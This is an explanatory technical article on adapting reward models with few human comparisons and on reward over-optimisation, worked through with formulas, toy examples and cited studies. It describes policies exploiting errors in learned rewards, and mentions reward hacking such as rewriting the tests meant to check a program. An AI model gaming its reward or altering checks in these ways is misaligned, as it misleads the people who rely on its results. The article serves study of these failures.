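# Few-shot adaptation of reward models and the risk of reward over-optimisation

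## Learned rewards, comparisons and over-optimisation

A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that assigns a score to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's attempt to close a drawer or a language model's answer to a question. Developers fit it to people's judgements about which of two behaviours they prefer, then train a robot controller or a language model to produce behaviour that scores highly. They can often adapt an existing reward model to a new task or person with between ten and a few hundred further judgements. The training that follows is risky because the score only estimates what people want, so a search for high-scoring behaviour may turn up behaviour that nobody wants.

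Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and in the textbook case it then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Language models fit the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, so the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses.

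### Why people compare behaviours

In chess, the result of the game can serve as the reward, but few tasks outside games have such an obvious one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where someone would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses the example of opening a door. If the robot is rewarded only when the door is open, it gets no guidance until it happens to open it. Adding rewards for being near the handle and for the angle of the door gives guidance at every step, but someone has to choose how to weight them. If the weights are wrong, a policy can collect the partial rewards and leave the door shut.

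Demonstration is the obvious alternative, but it fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still recognise good behaviour, so Christiano and colleagues showed them pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. In some domains they found this easier than giving numerical scores, and their answers were just as useful for learning what they wanted. Choosing the better of two text responses is similarly less work than writing an ideal one. Each such judgement is a comparison, which papers also call a preference or a query.

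### From comparisons to a learned reward

A comparison is a choice between two options and a reward is a real number, so something has to connect them. Nearly all the work in this field uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r is the learned reward, the number the reward model assigns. For a language model, the reward model gives the whole response one number. For a robot, A and B are trajectory segments, which are short runs of consecutive observations and actions, and r(A) is the sum of the rewards for each step in A.

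Dividing top and bottom by exp r(A) turns the formula into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero means a 50% chance that the person prefers A. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. In a robot segment of 50 steps, the gap is 1 if A's steps earn on average 0.02 more than B's. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two ratings predicting who wins.

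Because only differences between rewards matter, the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the reward of every response changes no prediction, so a learned reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses. Developers set the zero by convention. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward model's outputs so that summaries written by people had an average reward of zero.

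Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the predicted probabilities agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss(r) = −Σ [ m(A) log P(A beats B) + m(B) log P(B beats A) ]

If the person chose A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0. If the person called it a tie, both are one half. When the gap is 1 in favour of A, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person chose A. The pair adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss if the person chose A, and 1.31 if the person chose B. An uninformative reward model, which predicts 50% for every pair, has a loss of 0.69 per label.

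This loss penalises confident errors heavily. A gap of 5 in the wrong direction adds about 5 to the loss, as much as sixteen correct predictions with a gap of 1, and the error may be the labeller's. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so one wrong label can add no more than about 3 to the loss. The assumption matters more when labels are scarce, because one wrong label in ten comparisons is a tenth of the data.

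### From a learned reward to a policy

Once developers have a reward model, they can train a policy as in the textbook case, using the learned reward in place of a given one. Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries from it, asked labellers to compare them in pairs, and fitted a reward model to the answers. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the policy's summaries, and could repeat the cycle with samples from the new policy. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time. The agent kept acting while people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model was continually updated with their answers.

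The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition November 2026) describes this pipeline as now one of three stages in finishing a language model. The model first learns to imitate good answers. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Developers still use learned rewards for qualities such as style and tone, which nobody can write a program to check.

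The policy as it stood before optimisation is the reference policy, and much of what follows turns on how far training moves away from it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = average of [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ], over responses y drawn from π

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy assigns to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and it is 0 when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives a certain answer to a prompt one time in twenty and the optimised policy gives it every time, the divergence on that prompt is log 20, or about 3 nats. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this divergence from the learned reward during training, partly to keep the policy from writing summaries too unlike those on which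 they had fitted the reward model.

Best-of-n sampling optimises against the learned reward without changing the policy's weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy, used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 1.8 for best-of-16. Even best-of-60,000 reaches only 10, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

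### What over-optimisation is

The true reward is what the people giving the labels want. It can't be observed directly, so the error in a learned reward is hard to measure without collecting more human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the people with a large reward model, whose scores served as a known "gold" reward in place of the true one. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked both the gold and learned rewards. The two rewards rose together at first, but the gold reward later fell while the learned reward kept rising.

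Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it in summaries judged by humans. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

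Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimisation strictly, as requiring a fall in the true reward, though they also count a plateau among the results of optimising a proxy. A looser definition that includes plateaus is more useful to someone running a training job, since a plateau is already a reason to stop. "Reward hacking" is a broader term. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use it for both over-optimisation and behaviour such as rewriting the tests that are supposed to check a program.

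Bad behaviour at the end of training can come from a reward model that predicts badly, a policy that fails to learn, or over-optimisation. A reward model that predicts badly does poorly on held-out comparisons, those not used to fit it, even before policy training starts. If the policy fails to learn, the learned reward stays flat. In over-optimisation, the reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and the learned reward can rise, so only a new evaluation of the behaviour reveals the problem. Poor prediction calls for more or better labels, and a flat learned reward calls for changes to the reinforcement learning. Extra training might help a policy that learns slowly, but it makes over-optimisation worse.

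How soon over-optimisation starts depends partly on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from optimisation that grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no further gain. For 100 comparisons log M is 4.6, and for 64,000 it is 11.1. These values can't be used directly as settings for K, because the full formula contains another constant that depends on how far labels for one prompt carry over to others. The theory also assumes that the M comparisons are the only information about the reward, and the experiments that support it used 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover a reward model that has already learned from other tasks. The result still suggests that fewer labels support less optimisation.

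### How few is few

Hejna and Sadigh estimate that one person can reasonably answer around a hundred queries or fewer. At the speed of Christiano's contractors, a hundred queries would take five to eight minutes. An earlier robot-learning method needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, which would take 20 to 35 hours at the same speed.

Recent studies mostly use about a hundred comparisons or fewer. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with ten per task in offline robot learning, where the policy learns from recorded behaviour and does not act during training. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 to 400, depending on the task, to change the style in which a robot performs skills it already has. For language models, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) asks a new user for 10 to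 20 answers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 pairs per new user on one of its datasets, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) needs a few dozen, and *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses only 10 or 20, partly to limit the demand on participants' attention.

| Setting | Comparisons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Offline robot learning, per task | 10 | Yang and colleagues |
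| Fitting a language model to one new user | 10 to 20 | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Changing a robot's style | 20 to 400 | Marta and colleagues |
| Tolerable load for one person | about 100 | Hejna and Sadigh |
| Simulated robots, reward learned from scratch | 700 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 8,000 to 64,000 | Stiennon and colleagues |

These small numbers of labels can be enough because most of the information comes from other sources. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, whatever their size, and that training on the same labels four times instead of once did not help. The threshold is not universal, as the 700 labels for simulated robots show, but ten or fifty labels cannot determine how a neural network scores every possible response. Few-shot adaptation means adjusting an existing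 reward model, trained on other tasks or other people, with roughly ten to a few hundred new comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh pre-train on earlier robot tasks, reasoning that tasks involving windows and drawers have something in common with tasks involving doors. Shenfeld and colleagues learn a set of basic reward functions from many users, then ask a new user only enough questions to find the right mixture. The ten-label robot result is different because Yang and colleagues adapt no earlier reward model. They rely on recorded behaviour for the task and on careful choice of which pairs to label.

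The developer first takes an existing reward model and decides which parts of it the new labels may change. They then choose which comparisons to ask for, avoiding uninformative ones because they may only get a hundred. Next, they fit the reward model to the answers and optimise the policy against it, with some limit on how far the policy may move. Robot training often repeats these middle steps. Hejna and Sadigh pause at regular intervals for a batch of queries, reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights, refit it to all the new task's answers so far, and resume training. Finally, the developer checks the policy using fresh human judgements or some other measurement that played no part in the fit, because the learned reward rises in both success and over-optimisation.

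## Why a reward fitted to few comparisons can be exploited

A policy can earn a high learned reward and still behave badly for four reasons, which often act together. First, the labels may fit many different reward functions. Second, one wrong label may determine a ranking. Third, optimising for high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. Fourth, the optimised policy may produce behaviour unlike anything the labellers saw. More labels, better-chosen labels and lighter optimisation do not help equally with each of these problems.

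### Many reward functions fit the same labels

A reward model for language is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer, which turns the model's internal summary of a prompt and response into one number. Liu, Shi and Sun write the simplest version as

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises prompt x and response y, and η is a list of weights, one per feature. Each list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. A comparison reflects only the difference in reward between y₁ and y₂, which is η · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). Each comparison therefore constrains the weights in a single direction, the difference between the two responses' features.

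Fifty comparisons constrain the weights in at most 50 directions. With 4,096 features, that leaves at least 4,046 directions in which the weights can change by any amount without changing any prediction about the labelled pairs. Two reward models that differ only in those directions have the same loss but can rank a new pair of responses in opposite orders. Factors unrelated to the labels, such as the starting weights, determine which model a developer gets. Developers usually also train the layers beneath the final one, which adds more ways to fit the same labels.

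Some of the ambiguity left by the comparisons is harmless, including the reward's lack of a natural zero. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt. Shifting it does not change which response to a prompt scores highest, so the best policy stays the same. Ambiguity is dangerous when it can change the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

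Unlimited labels can remove the dangerous kind of ambiguity, which is about which policy is best. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choice probabilities for all pairs of complete trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. The rewards of individual steps may still be ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

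The guarantee relies on knowing choice probabilities, which show how much better one behaviour is than another. A single label shows only which one the person chose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small environments in which two reward functions produce identical error-free preferences between short segments but have different best actions. For example, suppose labellers compare single steps and always prefer A to B and B to C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit those labels, and so do 1.5, 1 and 0. If the agent must choose between one step of A and two steps of B, the first set favours A, by 3 to 2, and the second favours B, by 2 to 1.5. Learning the sizes of the gaps would take many answers to the same or similar questions, and fifty comparisons rarely provide enough.

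In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much equally accurate reward models can disagree. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fitted each copy to human comparisons five times. For Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different summaries highest among the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement. The same pattern held for chat responses, even with about 22,000 labelled examples to fit each reward model, and a few dozen labels leave far more room for disagreement.

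### One label can fix a ranking

Even when labels do bear on a ranking, there may be too few to outweigh a mistaken one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

The thousand comparisons give the correct gap. Option 1 should win about 731 of them, and the gap that best fits 731 wins and 269 losses is log(731/269), or 1.0. Options 1 and 3 are compared only once, so one of them has one win and no losses. The loss on that label is 0.31 if the fitted gap in favour of the winner is 1, 0.007 if the gap is 5, and 0.00005 if it is 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

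The single label is right with probability 0.73, in which case the fitted reward correctly ranks option 1 above option 3, but by far too large a margin. With probability 0.27 the label is wrong. The fitted reward of option 3 is then infinitely far above that of option 1, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses option 3, which is worth 0, over option 1, which is worth 1.

Collecting more data may not help if the rare pair stays rare. Zhu and colleagues consider n labels, each with a 1/n chance of being for the pair of options 1 and 3. However large n is, that pair is compared exactly once with probability about 0.37. A single label for the pair has a 0.27 chance of being wrong, so the probability that the pair gets only one label and that label is wrong is about 0.10. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.09. If the chance of comparing each pair stays fixed as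 n grows, the fitted rewards do converge to the true ones.

In practice the gap stays finite because training stops after a limited number of steps, and stopping early helps keep the ranking correct. Zhu and colleagues show that if all the rewards start equal, then after one step of gradient descent, the standard method for reducing a loss, they differ in proportion to each option's wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461, while option 3 has a balance of +1. The ranking is therefore still correct after one step, and goes wrong only with further training on the same labels.

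Few-shot adaptation offers less protection, because every option may be in the position of option 3. Suppose a developer asks about ten different pairs, once each, and the better option in each pair leads by 1. On average 2.7 of the labels will be wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is 4%. If the features connect related pairs, the labels for some can help correct errors in others, but ten labels allow little correction. The allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used does not solve the problem either, because the loss on a single label still falls as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

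### Optimisation selects for error

Even if the reward model has no systematic fault, and its errors are as likely to be positive as negative, optimisation favours responses with positive errors. The highest-scoring of sixteen responses may rank first because it is good, because the model overrated it, or both. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

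The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Across the possible responses to a prompt, let the true reward X and the error Z be independent normal variables with mean 0. The learned reward is S = X + Z. To find the average true reward of responses with a given learned reward, split X into a multiple of S and a remainder, X = cS + (X − cS), and choose c so that the remainder is uncorrelated with S:

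Cov(X − cS, S) = Var(X) − c (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0

c = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Because X and Z are independent normal variables, a remainder uncorrelated with S is also independent of it. The remainder therefore still averages 0 when S is known, so responses with learned reward s have an average true reward of c × s. The shrinkage factor c is the share of an apparent gain that is real. Gao and colleagues prove this result and an approximate version for errors that are small and bounded but not normal.

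To illustrate the effect of having few labels, set Var(X) = 1 and assume Var(Z) = 20/m, where m is the number of labels. Error variance often falls roughly as 1/m, but the constant 20 is arbitrary. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77, so best-of-16 gives an average learned reward of 1.77 times the standard deviation of S. The average true reward is c times that.

| Labels (m) | Error variance | Share that is real (c) | Learned reward | True reward |
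|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.68 |

The run with five labels has by far the highest learned reward but the lowest true reward, so a developer who compared the three runs by learned reward would choose the worst one.

Even so, optimisation does no harm under these assumptions, because the true reward is a fixed positive fraction of the learned reward and so rises with it. With five labels, more optimisation is merely inefficient. Because their gold rewards did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors broke these assumptions or another factor also contributed.

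Rare, large errors in the learned reward can make best-of-n selection perform worse as n increases. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward, except that one response in a hundred, chosen without regard to quality, has 10 added to its score. Best-of-16 usually draws none of these inflated responses and achieves an average true reward of about 1.5. Best-of-200 draws at least one 87% of the time and then selects an inflated response, however ordinary it is. The average true reward drops to about 0.8, compared with 2.7 under a perfect reward model.

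### Optimisation leaves the labelled region

A reward model is most likely to make rare, large errors on behaviour that labellers have seldom or never compared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data, but a reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the labellers saw, at lengths where adding more no longer improves quality. They think this effect is the main reason their gold rewards fell.

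Three options are again enough to show the whole rise and fall. Let the true rewards be 1, 0 and 0 and the learned rewards 1, 0 and 3, so that the reward model is exactly right about options 1 and 2 and badly wrong about option 3. The reference policy chooses the options with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The optimised policy multiplies each probability by the exponential of λ times the learned reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

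π_λ(a) = π_ref(a) exp(λ r(a)) / Σ π_ref(b) exp(λ r(b))

This policy maximises the average learned reward minus 1/λ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger λ means heavier optimisation.

| λ | True reward | Learned reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.84 | 4.04 |

At λ = 1, most of the probability that option 2 loses goes to option 1, and the policy improves. Option 3's probability starts so low that multiplying it by 20 before rescaling raises it only to 12%. At λ = 3, the multiplier is about 8,100, and option 3 has 92% of the probability.

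As λ rises, an option's probability grows if its learned reward is above the policy's current average and shrinks if it is below. Option 1 has a learned reward of 1, so the true reward peaks when the average learned reward reaches 1. This happens at λ = 1.18, with a true reward of 0.49 and a divergence of 0.48 nats. The learned reward rises throughout, so the peak cannot be identified from the learned reward alone.

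If the true reward X and the error Z were instead independent normal variables, the same procedure would raise the average true reward by λ Var(X) and the average error by λ Var(Z), so the average true reward would never fall as λ increased. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, derive the same value for the average error.

With best-of-n sampling, the true reward also rises and then falls, but it peaks higher than with exponential weighting. Best-of-n selects option 1 whenever the n draws include option 1 but not option 3, which gives a true reward of 0.73 for best-of-4, 0.85 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for best-of-100. The peak is higher because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while exponential weighting also responds to how far ahead option 3's score is.

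An ordinary test of the reward model would probably miss the fault. If the developer draws held-out pairs from the reference policy, 98% of them contain only options 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts those comparisons perfectly. When a reward model predicts held-out comparisons well but leads to bad behaviour once a policy is optimised against it, the problem is called reward misidentification.

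### The coverage argument

The example generalises. Write e(y) for the reward model's error on response y, the learned reward minus the true reward, and ε² for its average squared error over responses from the reference policy. The optimised policy π chooses responses with different probabilities, so its average error is

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × e(y) ≤ √(C × ε²)

C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π

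The last step in the first line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call C the coverage coefficient. It is 1 when π and the reference policy are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

In the three-option example, the reward model is off by 3 on an option with probability 0.01, so ε² is 0.09. At λ = 1, the coverage coefficient is 2.4, and the inequality limits how much the learned reward can overstate the true reward to 0.46. The actual overstatement is 0.35. At λ = 3, the coefficient is 85, and the limit and the actual overstatement are both 2.77. The overstatement almost exactly reaches the limit because all the error is on one rare option and the policy moved to that option.

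A reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare responses. If the reference policy gives a response once in C draws, the error on that response can be as large as √(C × ε²) without pushing the average squared error above ε². For example, if the average squared error is 0.01, the error can be as large as 1 on a one-in-a-hundred response and 10 on a one-in-ten-thousand response.

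Huang and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Take any method that draws responses from the reference policy and scores them with the learned reward. In the worst case, its true reward falls short of that of some better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C now measures how well the reference policy covers the better policy and can take any value from 16 up to the largest the reference policy allows. No amount of computation removes this shortfall. It shrinks only if the reward model becomes more accurate or if good responses become less rare under the reference policy.

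Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any one response by at most n, so the coefficient C is at most n, and the overstatement is at most √(n × ε²). Jain and colleagues report a result from Huang and colleagues that the loss in true reward can grow at about that rate. Under favourable coverage, best-of-n can still be as good as any method, but only with a well-chosen n, and the best n depends on an error that the developer can't observe directly.

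### How many labels are enough

The coverage argument takes the reward model's error as given. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, relate this error to the number of comparisons. They study the linear reward model η · φ(x, y), assuming that the features are fixed and that some weights η give the true reward exactly. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(d/n).

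Halving this limit takes four times as many labels. Cutting the number of features to a quarter has the same effect, and there is usually more room to cut features than to add labels. With n = 50 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 9 for d = 4,096 features and 0.45 for d = 10. Neither number is meaningful alone because the limit also depends on an unknown constant, but the limit is about 20 times lower with ten features, which is why few-shot methods adjust only a small part of the reward model.

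The limit measures error only in the directions in which the labelled responses differ. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons, but only two of them pair responses of different lengths. If the features are otherwise unrelated, the limit on the error in the weight for length is about seven times looser than for a feature that varies equally strongly in all 100, because in effect only two labels determine the weight for length. The total number of comparisons can therefore be a poor guide to how well the reward model has learned any particular preference.

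The constant in the limit also grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible rewards. This is because when one response is far better than another, almost every labeller chooses it, so the label carries little information about the size of the gap.

A good average fit does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which the policy that maximises the ordinary fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many labels it has beyond the first. They then show that a pessimistic version of the same fit succeeds. Pessimism means scoring a behaviour by a low estimate of its reward where the data leave the reward uncertain. The method has four steps:

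1. Fit the weights to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Use the error limit to define the set of all weights that remain plausible.
3. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any weights in the set.
4. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

A rarely compared option has a wide range of plausible rewards, so its lowest plausible reward is far below its fitted one. In the four-option case, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, its loss is at most a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by a term that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy, whereas maximising the ordinary fitted reward requires good coverage of everything the search might reach,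 which is much harder to get with fifty labels.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within a known range and the comparisons include the best option often enough. In the 2024 paper on iterative data smoothing, the same researchers tested the pessimistic method on simulated problems with 10 or 20 options and 60 labels. They didn't limit the range of the rewards, and the method still over-optimised, because subtracting a finite allowance for uncertainty can't correct an infinite gap in estimated reward. They ran only one random seed, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The set of plausible weights is also hard to compute for neural networks, so Zhu and colleagues suggest penalising distance from the reference policy instead, which keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover.

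This theory assumes that a label carries over fully to every response with the same features. Aouad and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model each response has its own independent true reward, so a comparison is informative only about the responses that appear in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the most that any policy can do is pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, and true rewards have standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

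σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

With p = 0.01, the limit is 0.6σ for 10 comparisons, 1.5σ for 100 and 3.3σ for 10,000. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit.

In their experiments, the gain still grew roughly with the square root of log M when the labels were noisy. The noise came from making a large gold reward model answer with Bradley–Terry randomness, which made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. They suggest that averaging out the noise takes extra samples, which a few-shot developer does not have.

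A real reward model falls between the two theories. Labels about politeness in one answer carry over to other answers, but imperfectly, and how far depends largely on what the model had learned before it received the new labels.

### What earlier tasks contribute

A prior is knowledge held before seeing the new data. The clearest benefit of a prior from other tasks or people is that it reduces the number of reward functions that remain possible. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues represent each user's reward function as a mixture of basic reward functions, so the new comparisons only have to determine a few proportions instead of thousands of weights. This works if every new user's preferences are such a mixture.

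A prior can also stop a single label from deciding a ranking. Suppose labellers compare options 1 and 3 once, and the true gap is again 1. If earlier tasks suggest a gap of about 1, the prior could be a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A wrong label would then move the most probable gap from 1 to 0.40, and option 1 would still rank first. If the prior had the same standard deviation but a mean of 0, the wrong label would move the most probable gap to −0.40. The ranking would be wrong, but the gap would be finite, so later labels could easily correct the ranking.

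The prior also weakens the selection of errors. If it is worth 15 labels under the 20/m rule, five new labels act like 20, and best-of-16 yields a true reward of 1.25 instead of 0.79. The learned reward falls from 3.95 to 2.50, which is an improvement because it overstates the true reward by less. This calculation assumes that the prior's errors are independent of the true reward, as label noise roughly is.

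A prior from earlier tasks helps with behaviour outside the labelled region only if those tasks covered that behaviour. If labellers on an earlier task had often compared something like option 3 with better options, the reward model might have learned to score it low. If no earlier task included anything like it, adaptation leaves option 3's false score in place.

Priors can also introduce errors. If earlier tasks wrongly suggest a gap of −1, again with a standard deviation of 1, it takes three correct labels in a row to put option 1 ahead. If the prior is more confident, with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes 23, which could use the developer's whole labelling budget on one pair. A tighter prior reduces the effect of both wrong and right labels, and there may be too few new labels to show whether it is helping or hurting. Chen and colleagues similarly note that, in reinforcement learning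 from data on several populations, pooling the data as if they came from one population often gives worse results than methods that account for the differences.

If a new user cares about something that no earlier user cared about, there may be no mixture of the earlier reward functions that represents it. Collecting more labels then helps identify the best available mixture, but that mixture can still be wrong. The √(d/n) limit no longer applies, because it assumes that some choice of weights is exactly right.

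Errors from a shared starting point are also hard to detect. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to select responses, other models fitted from the same pretrained copy scored those responses much higher than models fitted from different copies did. The models from the same copy shared some of the same mistakes. If a developer adapts one reward model several times, the resulting models may therefore agree because of their common origin, which is a problem for methods that use disagreement to measure uncertainty.

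These problems can combine. Suppose the earlier users preferred detailed answers and the new user wants short ones, but only two of the new user's fifty comparisons pair a long answer with a short one. The adapted reward model can predict the other 48 correctly while still rewarding length, and a policy optimised against it will write longer and longer answers.

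## Adapting a reward model to a new task or person

The main decision in adapting a reward model is which parts to update with the new labels. Updating more of the model lets it depart further from what it learned from earlier tasks or people, but it also means estimating more parameters from only a few labels. Researchers have tried methods ranging from retraining the whole network to keeping every weight fixed.

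### Retraining the whole network

The simplest way to reuse a reward model is to start from its weights and continue training on the new labels. Ordinary pre-training picks the starting weights that fit the earlier tasks best on average. Meta-learning picks the starting weights that fit each task best after a little further training. One version, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, nests one training step inside another:

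inner step: ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇Lᵢ(ψ)

outer step: ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(ψᵢ)

Here ψ is the starting weights, Lᵢ is the loss on comparisons from task i, and α and β are step sizes. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The inner step simulates adaptation by adjusting a copy of the weights to one task's comparisons. The outer step measures the loss of each adjusted copy, usually on other comparisons from the same task, and changes the starting weights to reduce these losses. To adapt to a new task, the developer needs only the inner step.

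Ordinary pre-training and MAML give different starting points, even for a model with a single weight w. Let the loss be w²/2 on task A and (w − 1)²/10 on task B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary pre-training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w = 0.17. An inner step with α = 0.5 halves the distance to A's best weight but reduces the distance to B's by only a tenth, so MAML starts closer to B's than pre-training does, at w = 0.39. MAML's starting point has a higher total loss before adaptation (0.114 against 0.083) but a lower one after one inner step on each task (0.049 against 0.060).

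Hejna and Sadigh applied MAML to reward models for Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They pre-trained on ten tasks, each with 25 variants that differed in where objects started and where they had to go. For each variant, they ran the benchmark's scripted policies with added noise, sampled 6,000 pairs of segments, and labelled them with the simulator's reward, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons. The method reduces the number of labels needed for a new task but requires a great many from earlier tasks, so it suits settings where those are easy to obtain.

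On a new task, the policy trained against the learned reward while the experimenters added 8 to 20 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Each time they refit the reward model, they started from the pre-trained weights and took up to 40 inner steps, stopping once the model agreed with 95% of the labels so far. If 40 steps were not enough, they switched to a standard optimiser. Returning to the pre-trained weights matters because MAML prepares the model to adapt from that particular starting point. A variant that started with the same weights but continued each refit from the previous one did worse.

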